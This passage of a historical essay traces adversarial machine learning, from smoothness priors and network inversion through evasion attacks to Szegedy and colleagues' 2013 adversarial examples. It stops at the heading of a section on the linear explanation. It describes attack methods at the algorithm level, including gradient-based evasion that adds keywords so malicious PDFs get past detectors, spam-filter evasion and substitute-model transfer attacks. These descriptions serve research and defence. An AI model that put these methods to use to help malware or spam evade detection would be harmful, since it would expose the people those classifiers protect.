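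Bishop also recommended applying the penalty directly, without any noise, as a practical alternative. Reed and Marks credit Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun with a system that calculated similar terms and back-propagated them through a multilayer network. In this method, called double backpropagation, one backward pass finds how sensitive the network is to its input, and another finds how to change the weights to reduce that sensitivity.

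The penalty in Bishop's result favours resistance to small changes in every direction, not only to random noise, but does not guarantee it. The length of the gradient is the slope in the steepest direction, so if the gradient at an image is small, any sufficiently small change to the image has little effect on the output. But training trades the penalty against accuracy, and the small factor $s^2$ makes the penalty weak. The penalty is also an average over the data, so it can be low even if the gradient is large at some images.

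Reed and Marks pointed out that with a finite training set, the penalty applies only at the training points, whereas regularisation usually applies everywhere. A function shaped like rounded steps can be level at every training point and steep in between.

For classifiers, there is a further weakness. Bishop repeated the calculation for cross-entropy, the loss that researchers commonly use when the output is a probability, and obtained the penalty

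$$\frac{s^2}{2}\left\langle\frac{\|\nabla y\|^2}{y(1-y)}\right\rangle.$$

If the network computes the probability $y$ from a score $a$ through the usual S-shaped function, the slope of $y$ is $y(1-y)$ times the slope of $a$. Substituting this turns the penalty into $s^2/2$ times the average of $y(1-y)\|\nabla a\|^2$. The factor $y(1-y)$ is 0.25 at an undecided output of 0.5, about 0.01 at 0.99, and about 0.001 at 0.999. Small noise therefore does little to discourage steep scores at the images the network is most confident about. A confident score has to fall further before the answer changes, but the penalty does not ensure that the score is high enough to make up for a steep slope.

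### Local and non-local generalisation

By the 2000s, the most prominent criticism of smoothness was that it did not take a learner far enough. The targets were kernel machines, a popular family of methods that includes support vector machines. A kernel machine predicts with a weighted sum

$$f(x)=b+\sum_i \alpha_i K(x,x_i),$$

in which the kernel $K$ measures how closely the new input matches each training example. With a Gaussian kernel, this is the same form as Poggio and Girosi's networks.

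Bengio (2009), in *Learning Deep Architectures for AI*, called such methods local. A local method predicts the output at a new input mostly from nearby training examples, so it needs examples in every region where the correct answer behaves differently. A non-local method can also predict well in regions without examples, by using a pattern it found elsewhere.

An earlier chapter, *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI* (Bengio and LeCun, 2007), shows that a weighted sum of $k$ Gaussians of equal width along a line can cross zero at most $2k$ times. Suppose the boundary between two classes is a sine wave, and a straight line through the middle crosses it 19 times. A Gaussian kernel machine needs at least ten Gaussians, and therefore at least ten examples, to reproduce every crossing, although a few numbers are enough to describe the wave.

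The extreme case is parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits has an even number of ones. Changing any single bit changes the correct answer, so a string's nearest neighbours are always misleading. A machine with Gaussians of one width, centred on the possible strings, needs at least $2^{d-1}$ Gaussians for $d$ bits, which is 524,288 for 20 bits.

Bengio and LeCun thought images posed a milder form of the same problem. If a letter W slides sideways across the frame, a pixel in its lower half turns from white to black and back four times. A capital U shares more pixels with an O in the same position than with a copy of itself a few pixels to the side. Distance in pixel space is a poor guide to what an image shows, so a method that depends on it needs a great many examples to cover every position, size and style of writing.

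They proposed deep networks as the remedy, for much the same reason that Hinton and colleagues had given in their example of apes and onions. Suppose a network has learned three yes-or-no features of points on a plane, each defined by a straight line. Three lines can divide the plane into seven regions, and the network can distinguish all seven even if its examples came from only some of them. The number of distinguishable regions can grow exponentially with the number of features, given enough dimensions. A local method would need separate parameters for each region.

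This criticism was about inputs far from any training example and did not question what happens close to one. Bengio described smoothness as a useful prior and wrote that it makes sense for a predictor to give an output close to $y_i$ when the input is close to the training example $x_i$. Deep networks would add generalisation to distant inputs, and would presumably still generalise to nearby ones. Szegedy and colleagues challenged the second assumption in 2013.

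There was less reason to presume this than it may have seemed. In a Gaussian kernel machine, smoothness is part of the formula. If the kernel is $e^{-\|x-x_i\|^2/\sigma^2}$, its slope never exceeds about $0.86/\sigma$, so the slope of the whole function is at most

$$\frac{0.86}{\sigma}\sum_i|\alpha_i| .$$

Anyone can compute this Lipschitz bound from the trained weights. A deep network has no such kernel, and its output near an image depends on features fitted to examples from all over the input space.

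Bengio and LeCun also questioned the link between generalisation and smoothness. They accepted that every learner needs some prior preference among functions, but saw no reason to privilege smoothness. A learner could instead prefer functions that a short computer program can express. It might then learn parity from a few examples and classify every new string correctly, even though flipping any single bit changes the answer. Good generalisation is therefore evidence that a learner's assumptions suit its task, but those assumptions need not include smoothness.

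### Evidence from noise and clutter

The practical evidence nevertheless seemed to favour stability. Reed and Marks listed eight studies in which adding a little noise to the inputs during training often improved generalisation and fault tolerance. If learning to ignore small disturbances also helped a network do better on clean test images, it was natural to think that accuracy and stability improved together.

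Bengio and LeCun made a similar argument about image recognition. They compared kernel machines with convolutional networks, which LeCun and colleagues had been developing since the late 1980s. Convolutional networks apply small feature detectors all over the image, each connected to only a few neighbouring pixels. The task was to find a small motif against random clutter. Bengio and LeCun argued that a kernel machine would probably need many templates showing the motif on different backgrounds, while a convolutional network would do the task easily, and they reported that their experiments confirmed this.

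It copes because a detector's output cannot change when the clutter falls outside its patch. This stability holds even for large changes, but only in pixels to which the detector has no connection. How sharply the detector responds to a faint change in the pixels it does use depends on the weights it learns in training.

The belief that accurate networks were stable had respectable support. In theory, generalising required some assumption, and smoothness was the standard choice. Training methods based on smoothness gave better results. However, these demonstrations disturbed the inputs with random noise and clutter, which seldom push an input in the direction that changes the output most.

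## Evidence of instability before 2013

Back-propagation can calculate which small change to an input alters the output most, and researchers used it this way from 1986 onwards. Some wanted to see which inputs a trained network would accept as a particular digit, such as a 3. Others studied how an attacker might get past spam filters and malware detectors. Both groups found errors that ordinary test sets had not revealed.

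### Running a network in reverse

Network inversion keeps a trained network's weights fixed and adjusts the input until the network gives a chosen output. In *Re: Network Inversion*, a 1992 message to an internet discussion group, Linden credits the first publication to Ronald Williams. In 1986, Williams trained a network on NETtalk's data and propagated the error back to the input layer. Linden and Kindermann developed the method independently and, in *Inversion of multilayer nets* (1989), proposed it as a way to test a network's reliability.

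Mache (1995), in *The Algorithm*, a page of the manual for a neural network simulator from Stuttgart, describes the usual steps. The program feeds in a starting pattern $x$, compares the output $F(x)$ with the target $t$, and propagates the error back through the network as it would in training. It then leaves the weights alone and moves the input a short way downhill,

$$x\leftarrow x-\eta\,\nabla_x\,\tfrac12\|F(x)-t\|^2,$$

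where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. It repeats this until the output is close enough to the target.

Suppose an image has two pixels, both at 0.5, and the network's output is the first pixel minus the second. The output is 0 and the target is 0.8. With $\eta=0.25$, the first step moves the pixels to 0.7 and 0.3, for an output of 0.4, and the second moves them to 0.8 and 0.2, for an output of 0.6. The pixels approach 0.9 and 0.1. The procedure could end elsewhere from another starting point, because pixels of 0.8 and 0, or 1 and 0.2, also give an output of 0.8.

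*Closed-Form Inversion of Backpropagation Networks* (Rossen, 1990) showed how to calculate such alternatives directly. Each hidden unit in the first layer responds to a weighted sum of the inputs. If there are fewer hidden units than inputs, some changes to the input leave all of those sums unchanged, and so the output too. A network with 256 pixels and 30 hidden units has at least 226 independent directions of this kind, and it is stable along them whether or not the image still looks like a digit.

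### Confident answers to meaningless images

Linden and Kindermann pointed out that a multilayer network trained with back-propagation can classify completely random patterns as confidently as the most typical members of a class. Vasconcelos's doctoral thesis on inputs that belong to none of the trained classes, *An Investigation of Feedforward Neural Networks* (1995), credits them with one of the first detailed studies of this problem. Vasconcelos traced it to the same cause as the networks' success with new examples, which is that a network assigns an input to the class it most resembles. This helps with unfamiliar handwriting, but the network still assigns a class however poor the resemblance is.

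He illustrated the danger with Smieja and Mühlenbein's "dog-paw test", in which a dog puts its paw on the drawing board of an unattended digit recogniser. The system should reject the mark, but nothing in its training determines what it will do.

The shape of the units' responses helps explain this. An S-shaped unit divides the input space with a flat boundary and responds strongly to every input far enough to one side, including inputs in regions without any training data. The Gaussian units in Poggio and Girosi's networks respond only near their centres. Vasconcelos cites a comparison by Lee on handwritten characters, in which Gaussian networks and nearest-neighbour methods readily rejected random shapes that back-propagation networks accepted. With enough training data, all three could classify real characters about equally well, so the difference did not show up in test accuracy.

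In *Inverting Feedforward Neural Networks Using Linear and Nonlinear Programming*, Lu, Kita and Nishikawa (1999) trained a network to identify the species of an iris from four measurements. They trained it on 60 flowers from a well-known data set of 150 irises from three species, and it correctly classified at least 93% of the remaining flowers of each species. They then computed 240 inputs that the network classified as one of the species, *Iris setosa*. Every input had at least one measurement near zero, which makes no physical sense for a flower.

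Lu and colleagues repeated the exercise with handwritten postcode digits. They produced 300 images that they could not recognise as digits, and the network accepted all of them. This network had learned from only 500 examples and got 78% of the standard test set right, so the iris result is better evidence that accuracy does not prevent such errors. Lu and colleagues explained that ordinary test data could hardly reveal these errors, because those data come from the same regions as the training data.

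Engineers tried to solve the problem by training networks on examples of what to reject. Linden and Kindermann's version, called negative training, added random patterns that belonged to no class to the training set. Bromley and Denker reused the method in 1993. Digit-recognition engineers called such inputs rubbish, and a category set aside for them a rubbish class. Vasconcelos objected that negative training did not guarantee a boundary enclosing the genuine digits on every side. He instead proposed "guard units", which run alongside the network and need no negative examples.

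Neither remedy addresses the kind of error that Szegedy and colleagues later reported. An image of a 3 with a few faint changes still shows a 3, so a system that rejected it as rubbish would also be wrong.

### How close inversion came to adversarial examples

Linden wrote in 1992 that inversion could easily produce counterexamples very near the boundaries between classes. A person could label them correctly and add them to the training set, which would move the boundary. According to Lu and colleagues, he and Kindermann had also tried to keep the result near a chosen input $x_0$ by adding a second term to the error:

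$$\|F(x)-t\|^2+\lambda\,\|x-x_0\|^2.$$

If $x_0$ is a correctly classified 3 and $t$ is the network's output for an 8, a low value means that an image close to the 3 produces nearly the same output as an 8. Szegedy and colleagues later solved a similar problem to find their adversarial examples.

Lu and colleagues criticised this formula because its two terms conflict unless $x_0$ already produces $t$. A large $\lambda$ keeps the input near $x_0$ but prevents the output from reaching the target, while a small one does not ensure the nearest possible result. They proposed searching only among inputs that produce $t$ and choosing the one closest to $x_0$, which they called the "inversion nearest the reference point".

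They applied this method to networks with only two inputs, mainly to trace the boundary between two classes from randomly chosen reference points. For the postcode digits, they instead tested how light or dark they could make part of an image without changing the network's output. The resulting images were unrecognisable. The same method could have measured how little a real digit had to change before the network misread it.

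### Classifiers with opponents

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of adversarial machine learning, dates the field to 2004, when researchers first attacked linear spam filters. Such a filter adds up a weight for each word and blocks the message if the total is positive. Suppose "lottery" and "winner" have weights of 2 each, while "meeting", "agenda" and "minutes" have weights of −1.5 each. A message with the first two words scores 4 and is blocked. Adding the other three lowers the score to −0.5, so the filter lets the message through even though it is still spam.

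*Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) cites Dalvi and colleagues (2004) and Lowd and Meek (2005) on evasion by such changes. It also credits Lowd and Meek with strategies for collecting a small but representative set of examples that an attacker could use to train a substitute for the filter.

Globerson and Roweis (2006) assumed that an opponent would delete features from the input, and trained the classifier to do as well as possible against the worst deletion. This favours classifiers that spread their evidence across many features. If a spam score of 10 comes from a single word, deleting that word reduces the score to 0. If ten words contribute 1 each, deleting any two leaves 8. Globerson and Roweis thus made stability against the most harmful change an explicit aim of training, though only for deleted features.

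*Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) reports that work on evasion before 2013 had covered only linear classifiers and classifiers for which at least one of the two classes occupies a convex region. A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The work left out neural networks and most support vector machines.

### The evasion attacks of 2013

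Biggio and colleagues extended the attack to any classifier whose score has a computable gradient. Let $g(x)$ be a score that is high for malicious inputs and low for legitimate ones. Starting from a malicious input $x_0$, the attacker solves

$$\min_x\ g(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,x_0)\le d_{\max},$$

where $d$ measures the cost of the changes. The program takes small steps down the gradient of $g$ and returns to the edge of the permitted region whenever it leaves it. The aim is to push the score as low as possible, because a defender could catch an input that only just crossed the boundary by slightly adjusting the threshold.

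They first demonstrated the method on MNIST, with a linear support vector machine trained on 100 images to tell 3s from 7s. They allowed a total change of 5,000 grey levels over the image, enough to turn about 20 pixels from black to white or to shift all 784 pixels by about six levels each. The changes were visible, and the classifier reliably mistook the altered 3 for a 7, although the image only weakly resembled a 7.

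Measured in L2 distance, a total change of that size can be anywhere from 0.7 to 4.4, depending on how the attack distributes it across the pixels. Szegedy and colleagues' figure of 1.62 for a small digit network falls within that range. Biggio and colleagues therefore did not necessarily allow a larger change in their earlier experiment, but they used it to produce a confident error and did not try to hide the change.

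Their main experiment tested classifiers on PDF files, which attackers use to deliver malicious code. They collected 500 malicious and 500 legitimate files, used half for training and half for testing, and averaged the results over five random splits. The classifiers counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a file's structure. Removing content might break a malicious file, so the attack could only add keywords. Adding them left the malicious code in place, so the correct answer stayed the same.

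Biggio and colleagues set each classifier to flag 0.5% of legitimate files by mistake, then measured how many malicious files it missed as the attack added up to 50 keywords. Five to ten additions almost always got a file past the linear support vector machine, regardless of how strongly it was regularised. The gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere, so the attack kept adding the keyword with the most favourable weight until that keyword's count reached the permitted maximum, then moved to the next. Support vector machines with a Gaussian kernel were harder to evade.

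Neural networks at first seemed much more robust, but the attack had stalled for a reason that had little to do with robustness. Their network passes a score $h(x)$ through an S-shaped function, so the gradient is

$$\nabla g=g(1-g)\,\nabla h.$$

The factor $g(1-g)$, which also weakened Bishop's smoothness penalty, is close to zero when the network is confident that a file is malicious, so the attack barely changes the file.

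Biggio and colleagues helped the attack progress by adding a "mimicry" term that pulled the file towards known legitimate ones. With this term, the attack evaded the neural networks far more often, but it became less efficient against the linear machine because it took a less direct path to the decision boundary.

In a second version of the experiment, Biggio and colleagues attacked a substitute instead of the classifier itself. They trained the substitute on 100 files labelled by the original classifier. Without the mimicry term, the files made to fool the substitute evaded the original only slightly less often than those made with full knowledge of it. This was an early case of what researchers later called transfer.

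### Why the expectation survived

Biggio and colleagues also came close to stating the general problem. They observed that gradient descent can lead to regions where data almost never occur, and that minimising average error does little to constrain a classifier's score there. But they treated this mainly as a difficulty for the attacker, who could not be sure that a file in such a region would fool the original classifier. They included the mimicry term partly to avoid those regions. They suggested that defenders add attack samples to the training set or penalise "blind spots", where a classifier accepts inputs unlike any legitimate example. They expected either measure to make the classifier flag more legitimate files by mistake.

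These results did not change the general view of generalisation, and the reasons must partly be inferred. The inversion experiments mostly concerned inputs far from any real example. Lu and colleagues described the results as failures of extrapolation and noted that extrapolating well was generally much harder than interpolating well. A researcher could accept all their results and still expect a network to treat a digit and a slightly altered copy alike.

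The evasion experiments started from real inputs, but readers could easily see them as a security problem. Biggio and colleagues contrasted security tasks with the usual setting, in which the data distribution stays the same after training. An attacker changes that distribution, so a classifier that fails under attack has not necessarily generalised badly in the ordinary sense. The examples probably encouraged this reading, because adding ten keywords to a file is a deliberate alteration and the changes to the image of the 3 were visible.

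Biggio and Roli later objected to the common belief that adversarial machine learning began in 2014. They argued that researchers working on deep networks had independently rediscovered phenomena already well known in the security literature. The earlier work supports much of this claim. It includes attackers' changes to correctly classified inputs, gradient-based attacks on neural networks and attacks through a substitute classifier. However, the neural networks in the PDF experiments had a single hidden layer and took about 100 keyword counts as input, so the experiments could not show whether a deep network that recognised photographs accurately would fail after a change people could hardly see.

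## The 2013 discovery of adversarial examples

Christian Szegedy, a researcher at Google, came across adversarial examples in 2011 but did not publish them for almost two years. In Scale AI's interview *Christian Szegedy*, he recalls planning a paper with a title like "Blind Spots in Neural Networks" and being too lazy to write it. Wojciech Zaremba of New York University then proposed a joint paper on odd properties of neural networks. Other contributors dropped out, and *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which appeared in December 2013, ended up mostly about Szegedy's examples. ICLR (2024), the machine learning conference that had accepted the paper, named it runner-up for its first Test of Time award, crediting it with helping to start research on attacks and defences.

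Researchers often interpreted a single unit in a network's upper layers by looking for what its most activating images had in common. Szegedy and colleagues' other finding was that a random combination of units picked out images that seemed just as coherent. Shalizi thought this vindicated the older idea of parallel distributed processing, in which meaning belongs to patterns over many units.

### The premise about nearby inputs

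Szegedy and colleagues began their discussion of adversarial examples with Bengio's argument that deep networks can generalise to inputs far from any training example. They pointed out an implicit assumption in such arguments, that generalisation very close to the training examples "works as expected". That is, for a small enough radius $\varepsilon$ around a training image $x$, the network should give the correct class a high probability at every $x+r$ with $\|r\|<\varepsilon$.

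The premise matters only if this radius is large enough to cover changes that people cannot see. Szegedy and colleagues assumed that such changes leave the correct answer the same, so if one altered the network's answer, the new answer was wrong.

### Searching for the nearest wrong answer

To test the premise, they chose an image $x$ and a wrong class $l$, and looked for the shortest perturbation that would make the network answer $l$:

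$$\min_r\ \|r\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l,\quad x+r\in[0,1]^m .$$

The second condition keeps each of the $m$ pixel values between black (0) and white (1), so the result is still a valid image.

This problem is hard to solve exactly. The condition $f(x+r)=l$ is either true or false, so it has no slope to indicate which way to move. Szegedy and colleagues replaced it with the loss the network would incur if $l$ were the correct label, which falls steadily as the network comes to favour $l$:

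$$\min_r\ c\,\|r\|+\text{loss}_f(x+r,l)\quad\text{subject to}\quad x+r\in[0,1]^m .$$

They solved this with box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method. Like gradient descent, it follows slopes computed by back-propagation, but it also uses the last few slopes to estimate how the surface curves, so it can take better steps. The box constraints keep every pixel within its permitted range.

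The number $c$ sets how heavily the method penalises the perturbation's length, and the method finds a suitable value by trial. Suppose there are two classes and the image can move in only one direction. At a distance $r$, the wrong class leads by $4r-2$, so the answer changes at $r=0.5$. With the usual cross-entropy loss, $c=3$ gives $r\approx0.23$, which is too short to change the answer. Setting $c=1$ gives about 0.77, which is longer than necessary, and $c=2$ gives exactly 0.5. The shortest successful perturbation therefore comes from the largest $c$ that still produces the wrong class, although the paper describes the search as one for the smallest. In 1999, Lu and colleagues had criticised Linden and Kindermann's formula on the grounds that a fixed weight either prevents the search from reaching the target or makes it overshoot. Trying different values of $c$ avoids this problem.

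If the loss were convex, meaning that any local minimum was also a global one, the procedure would find the shortest perturbation. A neural network's loss is not convex, so the procedure may find a longer one. The distances in the paper are therefore upper limits on the shortest distances, and the networks may have been less stable than the reported figures indicate.

### Digits

Szegedy and colleagues trained six classifiers on MNIST. Three were linear, with no hidden units, and differed only in the strength of their weight decay, which penalises large weights. Two were networks with two hidden layers of units that had S-shaped activation functions. A 100-100-10 network has 100 units in each hidden layer and one output for each of the ten digits. The sixth was an autoencoder, a layer trained to reproduce its own input, with a classifier on top.

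Szegedy et al. altered the training images until each classifier misclassified all of them, and reported the average root-mean-square change this took. For comparison, they added Gaussian noise to the same images, changing each pixel by an independent random amount.

| Classifier | Test error | Average RMS change for 0% accuracy | Error with noise of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight decay | 7.4% | 0.062 | 15.6% |
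| Linear, medium weight decay | 9.4% | 0.10 | 11.3% |
| Linear, strong weight decay | 20% | 0.14 | 22.7% |
| 100-100-10 network | 1.64% | 0.058 | 5% |
| 200-200-10 network | 1.54% | 0.065 | 4.3% |
| Autoencoder with classifier | 1.9% | 0.086 | 3.1% |

The 100-100-10 network had classified all its training images correctly before they were altered. The assumption that networks generalise smoothly to nearby inputs therefore failed for inputs close to images the network had classified correctly.

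Accuracy also did not reliably predict stability across the six classifiers. The 100-100-10 network made less than a quarter as many test errors as the first linear classifier, yet slightly smaller changes fooled it. The least accurate classifier, which got a fifth of its test answers wrong, took the largest changes to fool.

An average change of 0.058 is visible on a plain black background, though the digit stays easy to read, so the digit results alone do not establish that imperceptible changes can cause errors. They do show that the direction of a change matters a great deal. Random noise of 0.3, about five times as large, left the 100-100-10 network right about 95% of the time, and noise of 0.1 caused no errors on these images. In one illustration with much stronger noise, people could hardly read the digits, but 51% were still classified correctly.

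The geometry of a flat boundary explains most of this difference. Suppose a flat boundary lies at an L2 distance of 1.62 from an image, which matches the average RMS change of 0.058. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can move the image across it. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 per pixel has the same standard deviation along any single direction, however many pixels there are. Reaching the boundary therefore takes 5.4 standard deviations, which happens about three times in 100 million. The observed 5% is far higher, so real boundaries cannot all be flat and equally distant. Some digits must have been much closer than average to a wrong answer, or have had wrong answers in many directions.

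Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) showed in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* that, in general, the chance of a random perturbation crossing a nearby flat boundary falls exponentially with the number of dimensions if the perturbations have a fixed maximum length. They also tested ResNet50, a standard network for classifying photographs, and a deliberate attack succeeded on 94.2% of the images. They tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of those images, up to ten times as long as the successful attack, and only 2.5% of the images were misclassified even once. A researcher who checked stability by adding random noise would have concluded that the network was very stable.

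### Photographs

Szegedy and colleagues also tested two much larger networks. One was AlexNet, the convolutional network that had won the 2012 competition on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The other, which they called QuocNet, had about a billion weights and had learned its features from ten million unlabelled images from YouTube. They added a classifier to QuocNet to decide whether a picture showed a car.

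For AlexNet, the average RMS change over 64 images was about 0.0065, or less than two steps on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. "Intriguing properties of neural networks" magnified the differences ten times to make them visible in print. AlexNet classified every altered photograph in the paper's illustration as an ostrich. QuocNet's classifier also failed to recognise cars it had previously identified after changes to the photographs that were hard to see.

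"Intriguing properties of neural networks" states that its examples were chosen at random and that none were discarded. This matters because a few striking failures could have come from unusual images. The paper reports that, for every network and every sample tried, the search always found an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original. If a search succeeds on all 64 of 64 randomly chosen images, then with 95% confidence it would succeed on at least 95% of images from the same source.

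The change to each pixel was about nine times smaller for AlexNet than for the 100-100-10 digit network, but AlexNet's input is much larger. It is 224 pixels square with three colour values per pixel, which makes 150,528 values, 192 times as many as a digit has. The average change had an L2 length of about 2.5, compared with 1.62 for the digits, so the larger network was not necessarily less stable by that measure. The changes to its images were harder to see because a similar L2 length was spread over many more values.

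### Errors that carried over to other networks

Adversarial examples could still have been due to chance. Training starts from random weights and uses one particular set of examples, so each network might have had its own accidental errors. If so, an image altered to fool one network should affect another no more than noise does.

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples made for one classifier also fool others by giving each classifier's examples to the other five. The 100-100-10 network misclassified 20.3% of the examples made for the 200-200-10 network, but none of the images when they were altered with noise of 0.1 instead. In the other direction, the error rate was 6.6%. The two networks misclassified almost half the examples made for the linear classifier with strong weight decay, but those examples also changed the images the most.

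All six classifiers had learned from the same 60,000 images, which could have explained their shared errors. To rule this out, Szegedy and colleagues split the training set into two halves of 30,000. They trained a 100-100-10 network (A) and a 123-456-10 network (B) on the first half, and another 100-100-10 network (C) on the second. This time the researchers altered test images, which none of the networks had seen. The networks misclassified about 2% of these images before they were altered. The researchers also repeated the test after enlarging each perturbation to an RMS size of 0.1 while keeping its direction the same.

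| Images altered to fool | Network tested | Error at original size (about 0.06) | Error when enlarged to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B: same data, different layer sizes | 26.2% | 98% |
| A | C: different data, same layer sizes | 5.9% | 43% |
| C | A: different data, same layer sizes | 8.2% | 27% |
| B | C: different data and layer sizes | 5.1% | 22% |
| None (Gaussian noise) | C | 2.4% | 2.7% |

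At their original size, the perturbations transferred only weakly between networks trained on the two halves of the data. Network C misclassified 5.9% of the images altered to fool A, against 2.4% with noise of similar size. This is partly because the search stops as soon as it crosses A's boundary, so an image fails to fool C if C's boundary is even slightly further away. Enlarging the perturbations raised C's error rate to 43%, while noise of the same size still caused only 2.7%. Many of the directions that led to errors in A therefore also did so in C, although the two networks had no training images in common.

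This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples are accidents of one training run, or that they come from a network overfitting to its particular training examples. However, both halves came from the same collection of digits and both networks learned by the same method, so the experiment does not separate the effects of the data from those of the method. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples were "somewhat universal", but acknowledged that the examples became considerably less effective when the training data changed.

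More recent work focuses more on how similar the two networks are. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports strong transfer between closely related designs, such as smaller and larger versions of the same network, and weaker transfer between different families of normally trained networks. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), which studied networks that detect faked images, found that transfer was strongly associated with both networks having started from the same pretrained weights. The study also warns that low transfer does not establish that the target is robust, because it may only mean that the two networks are a poor match.

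In the 2013 results, the autoencoder seemed the most resilient of the six models trained to classify digits, because adversarial examples made for the two ordinary networks fooled it less than 3% of the time. But it was built and trained differently from the others, and examples made specifically for it fooled it on every image, with an average change of 0.086.

### How much each layer can stretch a change

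Szegedy and colleagues then asked how far a small change could grow on its way through a network. If layer $k$ can lengthen the difference between two inputs by at most a factor $L_k$, then a network with $K$ layers satisfies

$$\|F(x+r)-F(x)\|\le L\,\|r\|,\qquad L=L_1L_2\cdots L_K .$$

Each layer receives the difference that the previous one passed on and can stretch it again, which is why the factors multiply.

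Most layers of AlexNet multiply their input by a table of weights and replace negative results with zero. Replacing negative values with zero never moves two numbers further apart, so such a layer can multiply the distance between two inputs by at most the operator norm of its weights, which is the greatest factor by which the weights can lengthen any input. Szegedy and colleagues assumed that AlexNet's pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small region, also cannot increase distances. That is true when the regions do not overlap, but AlexNet's regions overlap so that one value can be the largest in up to four of them, and a pooling layer can therefore as much as double a distance. Szegedy and colleagues derived a separate limit for layers that normalise contrast.

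They calculated operator norms of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected layers after them. The paper lists these figures without multiplying them. Their product is

$$2.75\times10\times7\times7.5\times11\times3.12\times4\times4\approx790{,}000 .$$

A bound this large guarantees almost nothing, and allowing for the overlapping pooling regions would make it larger still. If pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1 and the winning class leads by 10, the guaranteed radius, $M/(\sqrt2\,L)$, is at most about 0.000009. Changing one colour value in one pixel by a single step out of 255 moves the image about 440 times as far, so the bound cannot rule out that this one step changes the answer.

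The bound does not establish that the network is unstable either. For a perturbation of length 2.5 to overcome the same lead, the scores need to change by only about three units per unit of distance, a tiny fraction of what the bound permits. Szegedy and colleagues stated that sufficiently small bounds rule out adversarial examples, but that large bounds do not imply they exist. They also noted that the bounds did not explain why the examples transferred.

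The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is usually higher than the network's true constant because the layers rarely stretch the same direction. For example, one layer might multiply the first of two inputs by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer might do the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the product is 100, but each input is multiplied by 1 overall, so the true constant for the two layers together is 1. *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) calls the product the "worst" of the bounds it compares. It obtains lower values by multiplying weight tables together before measuring them, which accounts for such cancellations. Calculating the exact constant is impractical, since *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proves that this is NP-hard even for two layers.

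Szegedy and colleagues suggested penalising each layer's factor during training to see whether this would improve generalisation. The product of these factors, which bounds how much a change in the input can change the output, has since become a practical tool for certifying stability. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) uses it this way, training networks to keep the bound small enough to be informative.

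### Training on the errors

Because adversarial examples can expose errors that ordinary data miss, Szegedy and colleagues proposed adding them to the training set with their correct labels. Engineers already trained networks on randomly shifted or distorted copies of images, but Szegedy and colleagues considered this inefficient because the distortions resemble one another and do not change as the network learns. They compared their proposal to hard-negative mining, a computer vision practice of finding the examples a model gets most wrong and training on them more.

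Szegedy and colleagues trained a 100-100-10 network on ordinary data mixed with a pool of adversarial examples, and kept replacing part of the pool with examples made for the current network. The network's test error fell below 1.2%. A network of the same size reached 1.6% with weight decay alone, and about 1.3% with carefully applied dropout, a method that switches off random units during training. On the 10,000 test images, the adversarially trained network made at least 40 fewer errors than the one with weight decay alone. It may have made only ten fewer than the one with dropout, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

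In "Intriguing properties of neural networks", training on altered images alone did not help. The network improved only when the researchers also altered the outputs of its hidden layers, kept a separate pool of examples for each layer, and used each pool to train the layers above. Examples for the higher layers seemed the most useful. This makes it harder to interpret the result as a cure for instability under small pixel changes, because much of the benefit came from perturbations that might not correspond to any faint change in an image.

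The experiment also measured only test error on unaltered digits, so the lower error does not show that the retrained network was harder to fool. Shalizi wondered whether retraining had merely moved the adversarial examples elsewhere. But the experiment did confirm that training a network on its worst errors could make it more accurate, much as earlier researchers had found when training with small amounts of noise.

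Sutton and colleagues trained networks on small colour photographs with added noise. Even large amounts of noise did not make the networks much less susceptible to deliberate attacks, and accuracy fell sharply.

### Rare errors near every image

Szegedy and colleagues ended by asking how a network that generalises well can fail on images that people cannot distinguish from the ones it gets right. They guessed that adversarial examples form low-probability "pockets" in the space of images, too rare to turn up in a test set yet dense, like the rational numbers, so that one lies near almost every test image.

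Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, constructed a classifier that behaves this way. It classifies numbers as positive or negative, correctly if the number is irrational and wrongly if it is rational. A number drawn at random from an interval is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier gets a perfect test score. But there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to every number, and the classifier gets all of them wrong.

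The example does not show that neural networks work this way. In an ordinary network, pockets of adversarial examples could at most be common enough for every image to have one within an imperceptible distance. Adversarial examples need not have low probability either, as *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018) cites a demonstration that they can also exist where data are plentiful.

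When Shalizi presented the paper in 2014, David Choi, a member of the audience, suggested that the effect might be general to high-dimensional spaces, where most of a region's volume lies close to its surface. In a ball with 784 dimensions, for example, 99.96% of the volume is in the outermost 1% of the radius. If the inputs that a network assigns to one class formed such a region, most points in it would be near a boundary. Real images are not spread evenly through such a region, though, so this argument alone doesn't show how near they are to a boundary.

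Szegedy and colleagues said they did not know how often adversarial examples occur and left the question to future research. Tanay and Griffin pointed to a larger gap in the analogy, which does not explain why training would create such pockets. The only cause Szegedy and colleagues had hinted at was that deep networks are highly non-linear. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that the main cause was instead their linearity.

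## The linear explanation of 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a linear function of many inputs can change a great deal over a short distance even if no single input has much influence. Linearity had seemed an unlikely cause of adversarial examples because many smoothness penalties of the 1990s did not penalise linear functions at all.

### How small changes add up

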